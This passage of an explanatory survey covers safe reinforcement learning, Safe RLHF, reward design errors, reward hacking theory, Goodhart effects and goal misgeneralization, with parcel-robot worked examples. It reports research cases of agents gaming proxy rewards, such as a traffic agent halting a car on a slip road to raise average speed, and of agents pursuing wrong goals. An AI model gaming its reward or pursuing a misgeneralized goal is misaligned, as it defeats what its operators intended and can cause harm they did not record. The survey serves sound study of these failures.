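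Tomilin and colleagues also trained four of the methods on camera images instead of sensor readings. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned a useful policy, even when it ignored safety. On the other three, the constrained methods earned less reward and still did not reliably stay within the limit.

Limits of zero are harder to meet. Wagner and colleagues trained agents on seven tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, and measured the share of episodes without a violation. Their method, SB-TRPO, reached 99% on a task where a car drives in circles, but only 68% and 66% on two tasks where a robot has to reach goals among many hazards. The most cautious method in the comparison reached 88% and 89% on those two tasks, but earned negative rewards. When Wagner and colleagues gave the existing methods a limit of 15 instead of zero, the agents became much less safe on the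 easier tasks without earning much more reward.

One reason for such useless caution is that an agent can reduce harm either by avoiding a dangerous place or by learning to behave safely there. Suppose the parcel robot could save time by crossing a busy lobby but hasn't yet learned to cross without bumping into people. Whenever the robot violates its limit, CPO ignores the reward and makes the change that most reduces measured harm. Wagner and colleagues construct a small environment in which this rule never raises the agent's chance of entering the risky area, although a perfectly safe policy there would earn more reward. SB-TRPO requires only a fixed fraction of the largest available reduction in measured harm at each update, so the agent can still learn to cross carefully. Wagner and colleagues prove that, in finite environments, an idealised version reaches the lowest possible measured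 harm and the best reward available at that level. The practical version relies on approximations, and they recommend further safeguards in deployment.

### When a penalty does as well

Contrary to Ray and colleagues, *ROSARL* (2023) argues that designers should write a better reward instead of adding a separate cost and a new learning objective. It derives a penalty for unsafe states and proves that an agent trained with this penalty minimises its probability of reaching them. In the paper's continuous-control experiments, agents with the penalty learned their tasks while avoiding unsafe states, whereas earlier methods often violated their constraints.

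But minimising the probability of harm is a different goal from staying within a limit. In the two-route problem, an agent that minimises harm always takes the slow route, even if the operator would accept 0.1 breakages. *ROSARL* therefore supports using penalties when a designer wants as little harm as possible, and in that case a large enough penalty also works in theory. The designer still has to identify the unsafe states, so this approach saves less specification work than it may seem.

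Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, criticize standard constrained methods for a different reason. These methods usually give a cost of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, so an agent has to collide many times to learn which situations are dangerous. Marchesini and colleagues start with rules such as "don't drive forward when an obstacle is this close". During training, they sample situations near the agent's current one and set the penalty to the share of samples in which its policy would break a rule.

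Marchesini and colleagues report that their penalty led to fewer unsafe interactions than penalties or constraints based on collisions alone, while the robots still earned good rewards. This is good evidence for more informative cost signals, but weaker evidence for penalties over constraints, because their agent received knowledge about obstacles that the others lacked, and a constrained agent might also benefit from that knowledge. They do point out that constrained methods usually estimate future costs separately, which is difficult in practice when the cost depends on the current policy.

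A penalty can also be easier to choose if the agent remembers how much cost it has incurred. In a grid-world experiment in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, penalties of 1, 5 and 10 all worked well, while a penalty of 0.001 had almost no effect. In the two-route problem, by contrast, no fixed penalty reliably produces the coin toss.

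The experiments suggest that a penalty can work about as well as a constraint when the designer wants to avoid harm as far as possible, or when the agent can track a budget. An adaptive multiplier's advantage is clearest when the designer wants to hold an average at a particular positive level.

### Helpfulness and harm in language models

Developers of language models face the same choice in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from people's judgements of its responses. A single reward has to balance helpfulness against harm. In 2023 Dai and co-authors proposed Safe RLHF, which learns a reward model $r$ from judgements of helpfulness and a cost model $c$ from judgements of harm. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains, the language model, with policy $\pi$, then solves

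$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d,$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is the model's response. A Lagrange multiplier adjusts the weight on harm during training, and a further term keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Dai and co-authors compared this with fixed weights and reported that the adaptive multiplier gave a better balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

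The limit applies to the average cost over prompts and responses, so it can permit some very harmful responses. The cost model scores harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below zero, so the harmless ones can offset the harmful ones. If every harmless response scored −1 and every harmful one scored 4, a model could give harmful responses one time in five and still have an average cost of zero.

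Some later methods change what they constrain. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence safety guarantee, and RAD (2026) constrains the distribution of costs. These changes address real weaknesses, since an average estimated from a sample can be wrong, and even the true average reveals little about the worst responses.

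Other successors simplify the training. SafeDPO (2025) replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates a response. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* returns to a fixed penalty. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) describes BFPO, which combines a yes-or-no safety label with people's preferences in one training objective. So the field has not settled on separate constraints or on adaptive weights. All of these methods still depend on scores or labels that identify harm correctly.

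### When the cost signal misses the harm

Suppose the parcel robot finds a third route, over a loading ramp that shakes the parcels. The route has a value of 9.5 and breaks 0.6 parcels per run on average. But the damage is inside the boxes, where the robot's sensors can't detect it, so the recorded number of breakages is zero.

The robot maximises value subject to the limit of 0.1 recorded breakages. The fast route has the highest value, 10, but its 0.2 recorded breakages mean that the robot can take it on at most half its runs. On the other half it takes the ramp, since the slow route is worth only 6 and looks no safer. The result is

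$$\begin{aligned}
\text{value} &= 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 9.5 = 9.75,\\
\text{recorded breakages} &= 0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.1,\\
\text{true breakages} &= 0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.4.
\end{aligned}$$

The robot meets its recorded limit exactly but breaks four times as many parcels as the operator allows. With correct records, the best policy would still be to choose between the fast and slow routes by coin toss, which gives a value of 8 and 0.1 breakages.

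If customers complain, the operator may tighten the limit, which makes things worse. With a recorded limit of $d$, for any $d$ up to 0.2, the robot takes the fast route with probability $5d$ and the ramp otherwise. Its true breakages are

$$0.2 \times 5d + 0.6 \times (1 - 5d) = 0.6 - 2d.$$

At a limit of zero, the robot always takes the ramp and breaks 0.6 parcels per run. A stricter limit makes the robot cause less of the harm its sensors record but more of the harm they miss.

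The Lagrange multiplier is misleading too. It was 20 before the robot found the ramp. Now the fast route gives only 0.5 more value than the ramp for 0.2 more recorded breakages, so the multiplier falls to 2.5. To the operator, it looks as though preventing each breakage now sacrifices much less value.

Switching to a chance constraint or an almost-sure constraint wouldn't help, because it would use the same records. A penalty of more than 2.5 per recorded breakage wouldn't help either, because it would make the robot go over the ramp every time. The operator needs to measure breakage better, for example by opening a random sample of boxes on delivery.

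Benchmarks can have similar gaps. Safety Gym's easier goal-reaching environments contain a fragile vase, but the robot incurs no cost for hitting it. In one CRAX task, the agent has to push a block while avoiding hazards, but the block can pass through them without incurring a cost. These deliberate simplifications don't invalidate comparisons between algorithms, but they mean that a robot with a perfect score may still do things an observer would call unsafe.

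### Learning costs from demonstrations and ratings

If designers can't write a complete cost function, they can try to infer one from people who already behave safely. One approach is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for a reward that makes the demonstrated behaviour optimal. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that this approach can be unsafe even when the demonstrations are perfect.

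The original two-route problem shows why. An expert who obeys the limit chooses between the routes by tossing a coin. Any reward that makes the coin toss optimal must give both routes equal value, so the robot may learn to take the fast route every time.

Learning a shared penalty doesn't solve this. Suppose two experts work in the same building under the same limit. The fast route is worth 10 to one and 14 to the other, while the slow route is worth 6 to both. Both experts toss the coin. For the coin toss to be optimal, the penalty on the fast route relative to the slow one must be exactly 4 for the first expert and 8 for the second, so no single penalty works for both. Lindner and colleagues prove that, in general, a shared penalty may not exist even if the learner knows both experts' rewards.

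Their own method learns a set of safe policies instead. Because expected costs are linear in the occupancy measure, any mixture of policies that satisfy the limits also satisfies them. If one demonstrator always takes the slow route and another tosses a coin to choose between the slow and fast routes, the robot may take the fast route with any probability up to one half. The method doesn't require the demonstrators' rewards or the original limit. In a driving simulation, it learned constraints that led to safe driving and carried over to new tasks, while methods based on inverse reinforcement learning often learned unsafe policies.

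The method is cautious by design. If every demonstrator happened to take the slow route, the robot could never take the fast one. This caution can protect against harms that nobody recorded, because if the demonstrators never use the ramp, the robot can't use it either.

But that protection depends on which features the designer uses to describe behaviour. The method compares policies by those features and assumes that the true costs are weighted sums of them. It excludes the ramp if the features identify the route. If the only feature is the number of recorded breakages, the method can't distinguish the ramp from the slow route, so the robot may use the ramp.

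Safe RLHF can learn a cost model for all kinds of responses because people can rate behaviour that no one has demonstrated. But raters can only penalise harm they notice. If they miss a dangerous error in fluent medical advice, the cost model may learn that such advice is safe.

### Limits that cannot be met

Sometimes no policy satisfies the limit. McMahan's algorithm can detect this in a small, known environment, but an agent that learns by trial and error usually can't distinguish an impossible limit from one it hasn't yet learned to meet. A Lagrangian method keeps raising its multiplier in both cases. Wagner and colleagues point out that at a limit of zero, the multiplier can never come down. An early series of accidents can therefore leave an agent overcautious for the rest of its training.

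The designer has to decide in advance what the agent should do if it can't comply, because a constraint defines which policies are acceptable but doesn't rank the unacceptable ones. SB-TRPO is designed to reach the lowest achievable cost, which may be sensible for a robot that has to keep working in a crowded corridor. If a robot might injure someone, the operator would probably prefer it to stop and ask for help.

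### Preventing harm during training

A trained agent may satisfy its constraints only because it violated them many times while learning. In Safety Gym, the Lagrangian agents still incurred about a quarter of plain PPO's average safety cost over training. Ray and colleagues explain that standard algorithms of this kind must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. Training in simulation avoids real damage only if the simulator represents the danger accurately.

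An average also doesn't show whether unsafe steps came in a row or were spread out. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) compare two runs with similar total costs. In one, the agent stays in a forbidden area for eight steps in a row, while in the other it never stays for more than three. They argue that the long stay is more harmful and teaches the agent less about where the boundary lies. Their measure therefore records the longest unbroken series of unsafe steps as a share of the run.

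Another approach is to check each action before the agent carries it out. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018), a *safety layer* replaces actions it predicts will be unsafe with nearby safe ones. In simulated tasks, agents with this layer never violated a constraint, while agents that only received a penalty did. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) shows that an agent trained with such a filter can eventually perform as well as one trained under hard constraints, as long as the filter doesn't block too many safe actions.

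The filter usually has to stay in place after training, because agents can learn to rely on it for safety. In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), only 0.22% of training steps violated the constraints when a filter was active. Once the filter was removed, all the trained agents violated them, even those penalized during training whenever the filter corrected them.

A filter must also predict which actions cause harm. If it predicts harm from the parcel robot's breakage records, it will let the robot drive over the ramp.

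## Checking whether the written reward ranks behaviour correctly

Even if a Markov reward can express the task and the operator can measure everything that matters, someone still has to choose the reward values. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested how well experts do this on a task with a simple, known answer.

In their task, an agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. A run lasts 200 steps, and the agent should spend as few of them hungry as it can. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it then can't eat until it drinks. The designer sets four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise expresses the task exactly.

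Thirty people with training in reinforcement learning had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings. Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy under each submitted reward. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. In the second layout, then, 53% of the experts failed to express the task even in the weak sense of making the right policy optimal.

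The study used one grid world and a short session, and seven of the participants were undergraduates. But most real tasks are much harder, and here every participant could have used the correct reward. All the available algorithms could learn from it, yet 97% of the participants added extra rewards to guide the agent.

Designers also usually work by trial and error. In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 practitioners had used it to design their latest reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten papers on self-driving. All eight teams that described their design process had used trial and error. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run.

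Trial and error has a weakness, because good results may depend on the algorithm as much as on the reward. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did the task. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Some disagreement was inevitable, because many of these rewards were wrong to begin with and changing the discount factor can change which policy is optimal. But the rankings also differed across algorithms for 107 rewards that gave the right behaviour in easy layouts, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.25. A designer who adjusts the reward until the agent does well has therefore found a reward and an algorithm that work together, and they may stop working if either changes.

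### Confusing reward with value

Booth and colleagues trace many of the invalid rewards to the way 83% of the experts in the study chose them, which was to ask how good each condition is to be in. One expert reasoned that it is better not to be thirsty than not to be hungry, and gave the agent a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. The best policy was then to stay at the water and drink forever, because leaving is risky. In the hardest layout of the smaller grid, the food is nine steps away, and the agent has only a $0.9^9 \approx 39\%$ chance of getting there without becoming thirsty. Only 30% of the experts remarked on how rewards add up over a run.

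The mistake is to confuse reward with *value*, the expected return from a given point onwards. Not being thirsty has value because it lets the agent eat, but it isn't the goal.

Suppose the parcel robot earns 10 for a delivery, which ends the run, and nothing otherwise, with $\gamma = 0.9$. When it is standing at the customer's door, delivering now has a value of 10, and waiting one step before delivering has a value of 9. If the designer enters these values as rewards, the robot earns 10 for delivering but

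$$9 + 0.9 \times 9 + 0.9^2 \times 9 + \cdots = \frac{9}{1-0.9} = 90$$

for waiting at the door forever.

A small change makes this harmless. The designer can instead enter how much worse each action is than the best one available, which is 0 for delivering and −1 for waiting. The robot then delivers at once. This is an example of *potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. The designer chooses any function $\Phi$ of the state, sets it to zero once a run has ended, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the reward at each step. Over a whole run the additions cancel, leaving

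$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

This amount depends only on where the run starts, so the ordering of policies doesn't change. A designer can therefore reward the robot for getting closer to the customer, as long as the robot loses the corresponding reward when it moves away again.

### How wrong can a proxy be?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set a very strict standard for a proxy reward. They call the proxy and the true reward *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

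$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. Suppose the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen. If the robot either always or never cleans each room, this proxy is unhackable. A plan with a higher proxy return gains at least 1 in true reward from the attic and bedroom and loses at most 1 by skipping the kitchen, so its true return is never lower. But a proxy that rewards only the attic ranks cleaning just the attic, with a true reward of 1, above cleaning the other two rooms, with a true reward of 2.

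Once the robot can act randomly, even the better proxy is hackable. Cleaning only the attic every day has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic on half the days has a proxy return of 0.5 but a true return of 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. Two rewards are *equivalent* if they rank policies in the same order, and a reward is *trivial* if it ranks all policies equally. A set of policies contains an *open set* if it includes some policy and every policy with sufficiently similar action probabilities. Their Theorem 1 states that, on any set of policies that contains an open set, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent.

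The proof relies on expected return being linear in the occupancy measure. For a policy inside the open set, the occupancy measures with the same true return form a hyperplane, with higher returns on one side and lower returns on the other. Those with the same proxy return form a second hyperplane through the same point. If the hyperplanes cross, they divide the surrounding space into four regions, and in one of these the proxy return is higher but the true return is lower. Small changes in the action probabilities can move the occupancy measure in any available direction, so some policy lies in that region and the pair of rewards is hackable. The pair is unhackable only if the hyperplanes coincide and returns increase on the same side, in which case the two rewards rank all policies identically.

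Considering only a finite set of policies avoids the problem, but considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't, because both of those sets contain open sets. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any finite set whose policies don't all have the same occupancy measure, every reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent. They find this proxy by gradually changing the reward until two policies that it ranked differently first tie. The result covers deterministic policies, but neural networks usually learn action probabilities, so the theorem about open sets is more relevant to them.

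### A hackable proxy can still be harmless

The theorem doesn't show that training will find a misranked pair of policies, or that much true return is lost if it does. Suppose the cleaning robot's proxy reward is 0.9 for the kitchen and 1 for each of the other two rooms. This proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning only the attic every day above cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic on 5% of days, even though the second policy has a slightly higher true return. But the best policy under the proxy is still to clean all three rooms.

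Over all policies, a non-trivial proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, and designers rarely need that much. Skalse and colleagues say their definition may be too strict. It also counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return, which training is unlikely to find. They give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They suggest that future definitions ignore small differences in true return and account for how likely training is to reach each policy.

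Even so, they conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The theorem implies that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, but not that optimizing them is unsafe, because a hackable reward can still have a good optimum. More convincingly, they recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a safe setting and then validating the policy before deployment.

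Laidlaw and co-authors proposed a looser definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts. It covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if optimising it gives a lower true return than the reference policy. If the cleaning robot's reference policy cleans each room on half the days, its true return is 1.5. A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom is then not hackable, because optimising it gives a true return of at least 2. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable if the robot then skips the other rooms, because its true return falls to 1.

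This definition is closer to what an operator cares about, though it depends on the reference policy. It can also be satisfied under the assumptions of the 2025 paper, which uses feedback to correct a proxy and proves that a policy optimised for the corrected reward does at least as well as the reference policy.

### Why optimisation helps before it harms

A proxy reward often works well early in training and causes trouble only later. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Karwowski and colleagues explain the pattern using the geometry of occupancy measures.

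Suppose that on each run the parcel robot makes two separate choices. It carries a second parcel with probability $x$ and drives fast with probability $y$. The proxy return is $2x + y$, but fast driving does harm, so the true return is $x - y$. The robot starts with $x = y = 0.5$, which gives a true return of 0.

Training moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest, so $x$ rises twice as fast as $y$. When $x$ reaches 1, $y$ has reached 0.75 and the true return has risen to 0.25. The robot now always carries a second parcel, so it can raise the proxy further only by driving fast more often. As $y$ rises from 0.75 to 1, the true return falls back to 0.

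The same thing can happen in any finite environment. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, training at first improves both returns. When the policy reaches a face of the polytope of possible occupancy measures, it has to continue along that face, which may lower the true return. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of movement falls as training continues. As this gain shrinks, a smaller difference between the two rewards can make the true return fall, so the risk grows with further training.

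They also measured how often the true return rises and then falls. They generated grid worlds, trees and random environments, drew random pairs of rewards, and used mixtures of each pair as proxies of varying accuracy. The true return dropped below its peak in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. This shows that the effect doesn't require an unusual environment, but we can infer little from the percentage about rewards that people write, because the rewards here were random.

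A designer who knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most $\theta$ can train safely by stopping when the proxy gain per unit of movement falls below $\sin\theta$ times its largest possible rate. In the example the angle is about 72 degrees, so the threshold is 95% of that rate. The proxy rises at the full rate on the first stretch and at only 45% of it on the second, so the rule stops the robot at the turn, where its true return is 0.25.

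The rule prevented a drop in all of the experiments, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It guards against a drop in every possible true reward within the angle, so it often stops while the actual one is still improving. If the designer's estimate of $\theta$ is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. Early stopping also can't fix a bad proxy. In the example, the best true return is 1, which the robot would get by always carrying a second parcel and never driving fast.

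### What happens when the agent gets better

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied misspecified rewards in richer settings: traffic control, COVID-19 response, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards, trained agents on them, and measured the true reward separately. In most experiments they varied the size of the agent's neural network, and in a few they varied the training time, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its observations.

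In five of the nine cases, more capable agents obtained a lower true reward. In four of those, the reward dropped abruptly as the agents' behaviour suddenly changed, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*. In one traffic task, where some cars had to merge onto a highway, the true objective included a short average commute, but the proxy used average speed instead. Smaller networks learned to merge with only a slight delay to other cars. Larger ones stopped their car on the slip road, so its passengers never arrived, but the average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down.

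Pan and colleagues sort the nine proxies into three types, and the type seems to matter. Four proxies gave the wrong weights to the right considerations, and only one of them led to a drop. Four others replaced or left out a consideration, and three of them led to a drop. The last measured the right thing in too small an area, and it also led to a drop. With so few cases, this pattern is only suggestive, but it agrees with the cleaning example, where a slightly wrong weight left the optimum unchanged.

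The researchers made the proxies wrong on purpose, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often rewards fail in practice. Some of the failures also depend on whose objective counts as true. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk more, which the proxy rewarded, but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as misalignment because their true objective was the lowest expected cost of treatment, but many patients would prefer the proxy.

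The count may also miss failures that appear only with longer training. Pan and colleagues list no drop in true reward for the Riverraid proxy that underweights smooth movement. But when they trained an agent for longer on a proxy of this kind, the true reward rose and then fell.

They sampled 30 runs from each of several agents and measured the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. Agents exploited the proxy even when the correlation was strongly positive. Among the environments they tested, it was negative only in the merging task where average speed replaced commute time. The correlation was also lower for trained agents than for agents early in training, so a check on early behaviour can make a proxy look safer than it is.

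They also tried to detect bad policies without access to the true reward, by comparing an agent's actions with those of a trusted but less capable agent. Guessing would score 50%. One detector scored 89% on a traffic task but 45% on the COVID-19 task, and each of the three detectors they report scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks.

### When the reward comes from people

Many designers train a reward model on human judgements instead of writing the reward by hand. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) show in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that such a model can be accurate on its data and still lead to a bad policy. They measure how bad the policy is by its *regret*, the gap between its true return and the best possible return.

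The main cause is that the trained agent's behaviour differs from the behaviour in the data. Suppose people rate 1,000 runs by the parcel robot, and one goes over the loading ramp. The reward model scores the other 999 perfectly but gives the ramp a value of 12 instead of its true value of 2. The average error is $10/1000 = 0.01$. But the fast route has a value of 10, so a robot optimised for this reward model takes the ramp on every run and loses 8 in true value each time.

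A low enough error would prevent this if the data covered every possible run. If each run makes up at least a share $p$ of the data and the average error is $\varepsilon$, the error on any one run is at most $\varepsilon/p$. The regret is then at most $2\varepsilon/p$, by the same argument as for the nearest Markov reward. With $p = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 20, which is too large to be useful. A bound of 1 would require an average error of 0.0005. In a large environment, some runs are missing from the data, and the average error then puts no limit on the regret.

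Larger reward models and more training data help. Karwowski and colleagues describe an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), who trained language models against a learned reward and judged them by a second reward that stood in for the true one. Performance on the second reward rose and then fell, but it fell more gently when the reward model was larger or had more training data.

A learner can also misinterpret the data if it has the wrong model of how people's choices reflect what they want. If a courier always takes the slow route because nobody told her about the fast one, a learner that assumes she knows every route will infer that she dislikes the fast one. Observing more of her trips will only make the learner more confident in that mistake.

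Some errors in the model of the person don't show up until later. A common model assumes that people usually choose the better option but sometimes slip. If the fast route is better by $\Delta$, a person chooses it with probability

$$P(\text{fast}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means fewer slips. Suppose that $\Delta = 4$ and $\beta = 0.25$, so the person takes the fast route 73% of the time. A learner that assumes $\beta = 1$ will infer that $\Delta = 1$. If it shrinks every difference by the same factor, the ranking doesn't change and the mistake does no harm. But suppose the operator then adds a penalty of 10 per broken parcel. The fast route breaks 0.2 parcels on average, so the penalty costs it 2. With the true difference of 4 the fast route is still better, but with the inferred difference of 1 the robot switches to the slow one.

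Behaviour alone can't fully settle which model is right. A person who pursues a goal perfectly behaves exactly like someone with the opposite goal who always makes the worst possible choice. Mindermann and Armstrong argued in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to infer what irrational people want, so the learner needs further assumptions.

People may also report value when the learner expects reward. Booth and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Knox and Stone in which non-experts who trained an agent with feedback largely ignored how rewards accumulate, as the experts did in the food-and-water task. If people rate how promising each moment looks and the learner adds up their ratings as rewards, the robot again waits at the door. If their ratings instead compare each action with the best alternative, adding them up does no harm. So a designer has to find out what people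 mean by their ratings.

### Checking the reward before training

The most direct check is to compute the best policy under the written reward in a small model of the task and see how that policy behaves. Booth and colleagues judged the experts' rewards this way, and the check would have exposed every invalid one before any training. The designer should repeat it in several layouts, since 11 of the 30 rewards worked with neighbouring corners but not with opposite ones.

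Choosing layouts that will expose errors in a reward is difficult. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that searches for environments likely to do so. In tests with simulated designers, it led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or by difficulty. One environment that exposed an error was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the reward caused a self-driving car to crash.

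When the task is too large to solve in advance, the designer can compare the reward's ranking of sample behaviours with their own. Suppose the operator gives the parcel robot 10 for a delivery, −5 for a broken parcel and −0.1 for each step, without discounting. A run ends when the robot delivers, falls down the stairs or reaches 200 steps. The table lists four behaviours, from best to worst in the operator's view.

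| Behaviour | Steps | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers an intact parcel | 60 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Delivers a broken parcel | 30 | 10 − 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Stays on its charger | 200 | −20 |
| Falls down the stairs and breaks the parcel | 10 | −5 − 1 = −6 |

The reward ranks five of the six pairs correctly, but it ranks falling down the stairs above staying on the charger. A robot that hasn't yet learned to deliver could therefore raise its return by falling down the stairs. The operator can fix this with a penalty of more than 14 for a fall.

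*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns this kind of comparison into a score for how well a reward's ranking of distributions of runs agrees with a person's. It warns that the score will mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the approach from tuning rewards by hand to learning them. A single score is useful for comparing drafts, but the operator should also check which pairs are reversed, because here the reward ranks five out of six pairs correctly and reverses the dangerous one.

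Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one to state the task and one to help the agent learn. The designer can then change the training reward and still judge every agent by the same measure. For the food-and-water task, that measure is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

A reward can pass all these checks and still fail in a situation that nobody considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the environments the designer had in mind. An agent that meets a new kind of terrain considers several possible meanings of the written reward and plans cautiously. This can prevent some accidents, but it may also make the agent avoid safe terrain.

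A designer who thinks up the sample behaviours in advance is also unlikely to include the one that exploits the reward. In the traffic task, the designer would have had to imagine a car that parks on the slip road to speed up the other cars. The designer should therefore add the trained agent's runs to the sample and redo the ranking, especially after moving to a larger network or training for longer.

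## Checking whether the agent learned what the reward asks for

Even with a correct reward, a designer still has to check whether training produced the behaviour that earns the most reward. The agent may never come across that behaviour. It may also learn a different behaviour that earns just as much in training, so that the mistake appears only in new situations.

### When the reward is hard to find

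Suppose the parcel robot has to take the correct turn at 20 junctions in a row to reach a customer. Each junction offers two turns, and a wrong one sends the robot back to the start. The operator gives a reward of 1 for a delivery and 0 for everything else. With a discount factor below 1, the only optimal policy is to take the correct turn every time, so the reward is right. But until its first delivery, all turns look equally good to the robot, and it can only choose at random. On average, it needs $2^{21} - 2$ moves, or about 2.1 million, to make that delivery.

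A reward of 0 for each correct turn and −1 for each wrong one has the same optimal policy, but the robot learns it much faster. Suppose the robot uses *Q-learning*, a standard method that keeps an estimate of each action's value in each state and updates it after every move. The estimates start at zero, and the robot takes the action with the highest estimate, choosing at random if there is a tie. A wrong turn lowers its estimate below zero, while the estimate for the correct turn stays at zero, so the robot never repeats a mistake. It makes at most 20 mistakes, and the attempts that end in them take at most $1 + 2 + \cdots + 20 = 210$ moves in total.

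A reward can define the task, and it can also leave "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn it. Abel and colleagues distinguish these two roles, and their theorems concern only the first. In the junction example, the agent learns well from the second reward because the operator already knew the correct turn everywhere, and an operator who knows that hardly needs reinforcement learning. Potential-based shaping requires only a rough measure of progress, such as the distance to the customer.

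### Two rewards in one grid world

Abel and colleagues also compared two rewards experimentally in the textbook four-by-three grid world, which has a goal cell and a fire cell. Whenever the agent moves, it slips with probability 0.35 and goes at right angles to its chosen direction. The usual reward gives 1 for entering the goal and −1 for entering the fire. For the other reward, they chose two acceptable policies and used their linear program to find a reward that makes exactly those two optimal.

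They trained a Q-learning agent 50 times on each reward, each time for 250 episodes of 10 steps. The agent took a random action a fifth of the time to explore. After each episode, they measured how closely its current policy, without the random actions, matched the nearer of the two acceptable policies. A score of 1 meant a match in every state the agent would reach.

With the designed reward, the agent quickly learned an acceptable policy. With the usual reward, it took longer, and its score levelled off slightly below 1. The gap comes from the rewards rather than from a failure to learn. They don't make exactly the same policies optimal, so even an agent that had learned the usual reward perfectly could score below 1. Under the acceptable policies, which are extremely cautious, an agent next to the fire chooses a safe direction and waits for a slip to carry it onwards. The usual reward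 favours somewhat different behaviour, and Abel and colleagues say that neither behaviour is necessarily better.

The difference in speed is better evidence that rewards can differ in how well agents learn from them, but the measure favours the designed reward here too. As Abel and colleagues point out, the acceptable policies also contain a lot of knowledge about the solution. A cleaner experiment would compare rewards that have the same optimal policies, as in the junction example.

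### An agent that ran past the coin

Fast learning doesn't guarantee that the agent has learned the right goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this problem. Its best-known example uses CoinRun, a game that generates its levels automatically. The agent starts on the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to reach it reliably from the pixels on the screen.

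The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies on the way, so its skills had carried over to the new levels without the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a failure of capability, where the agent dies or gets stuck. They consider the wrong goal more dangerous, because a capable agent can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

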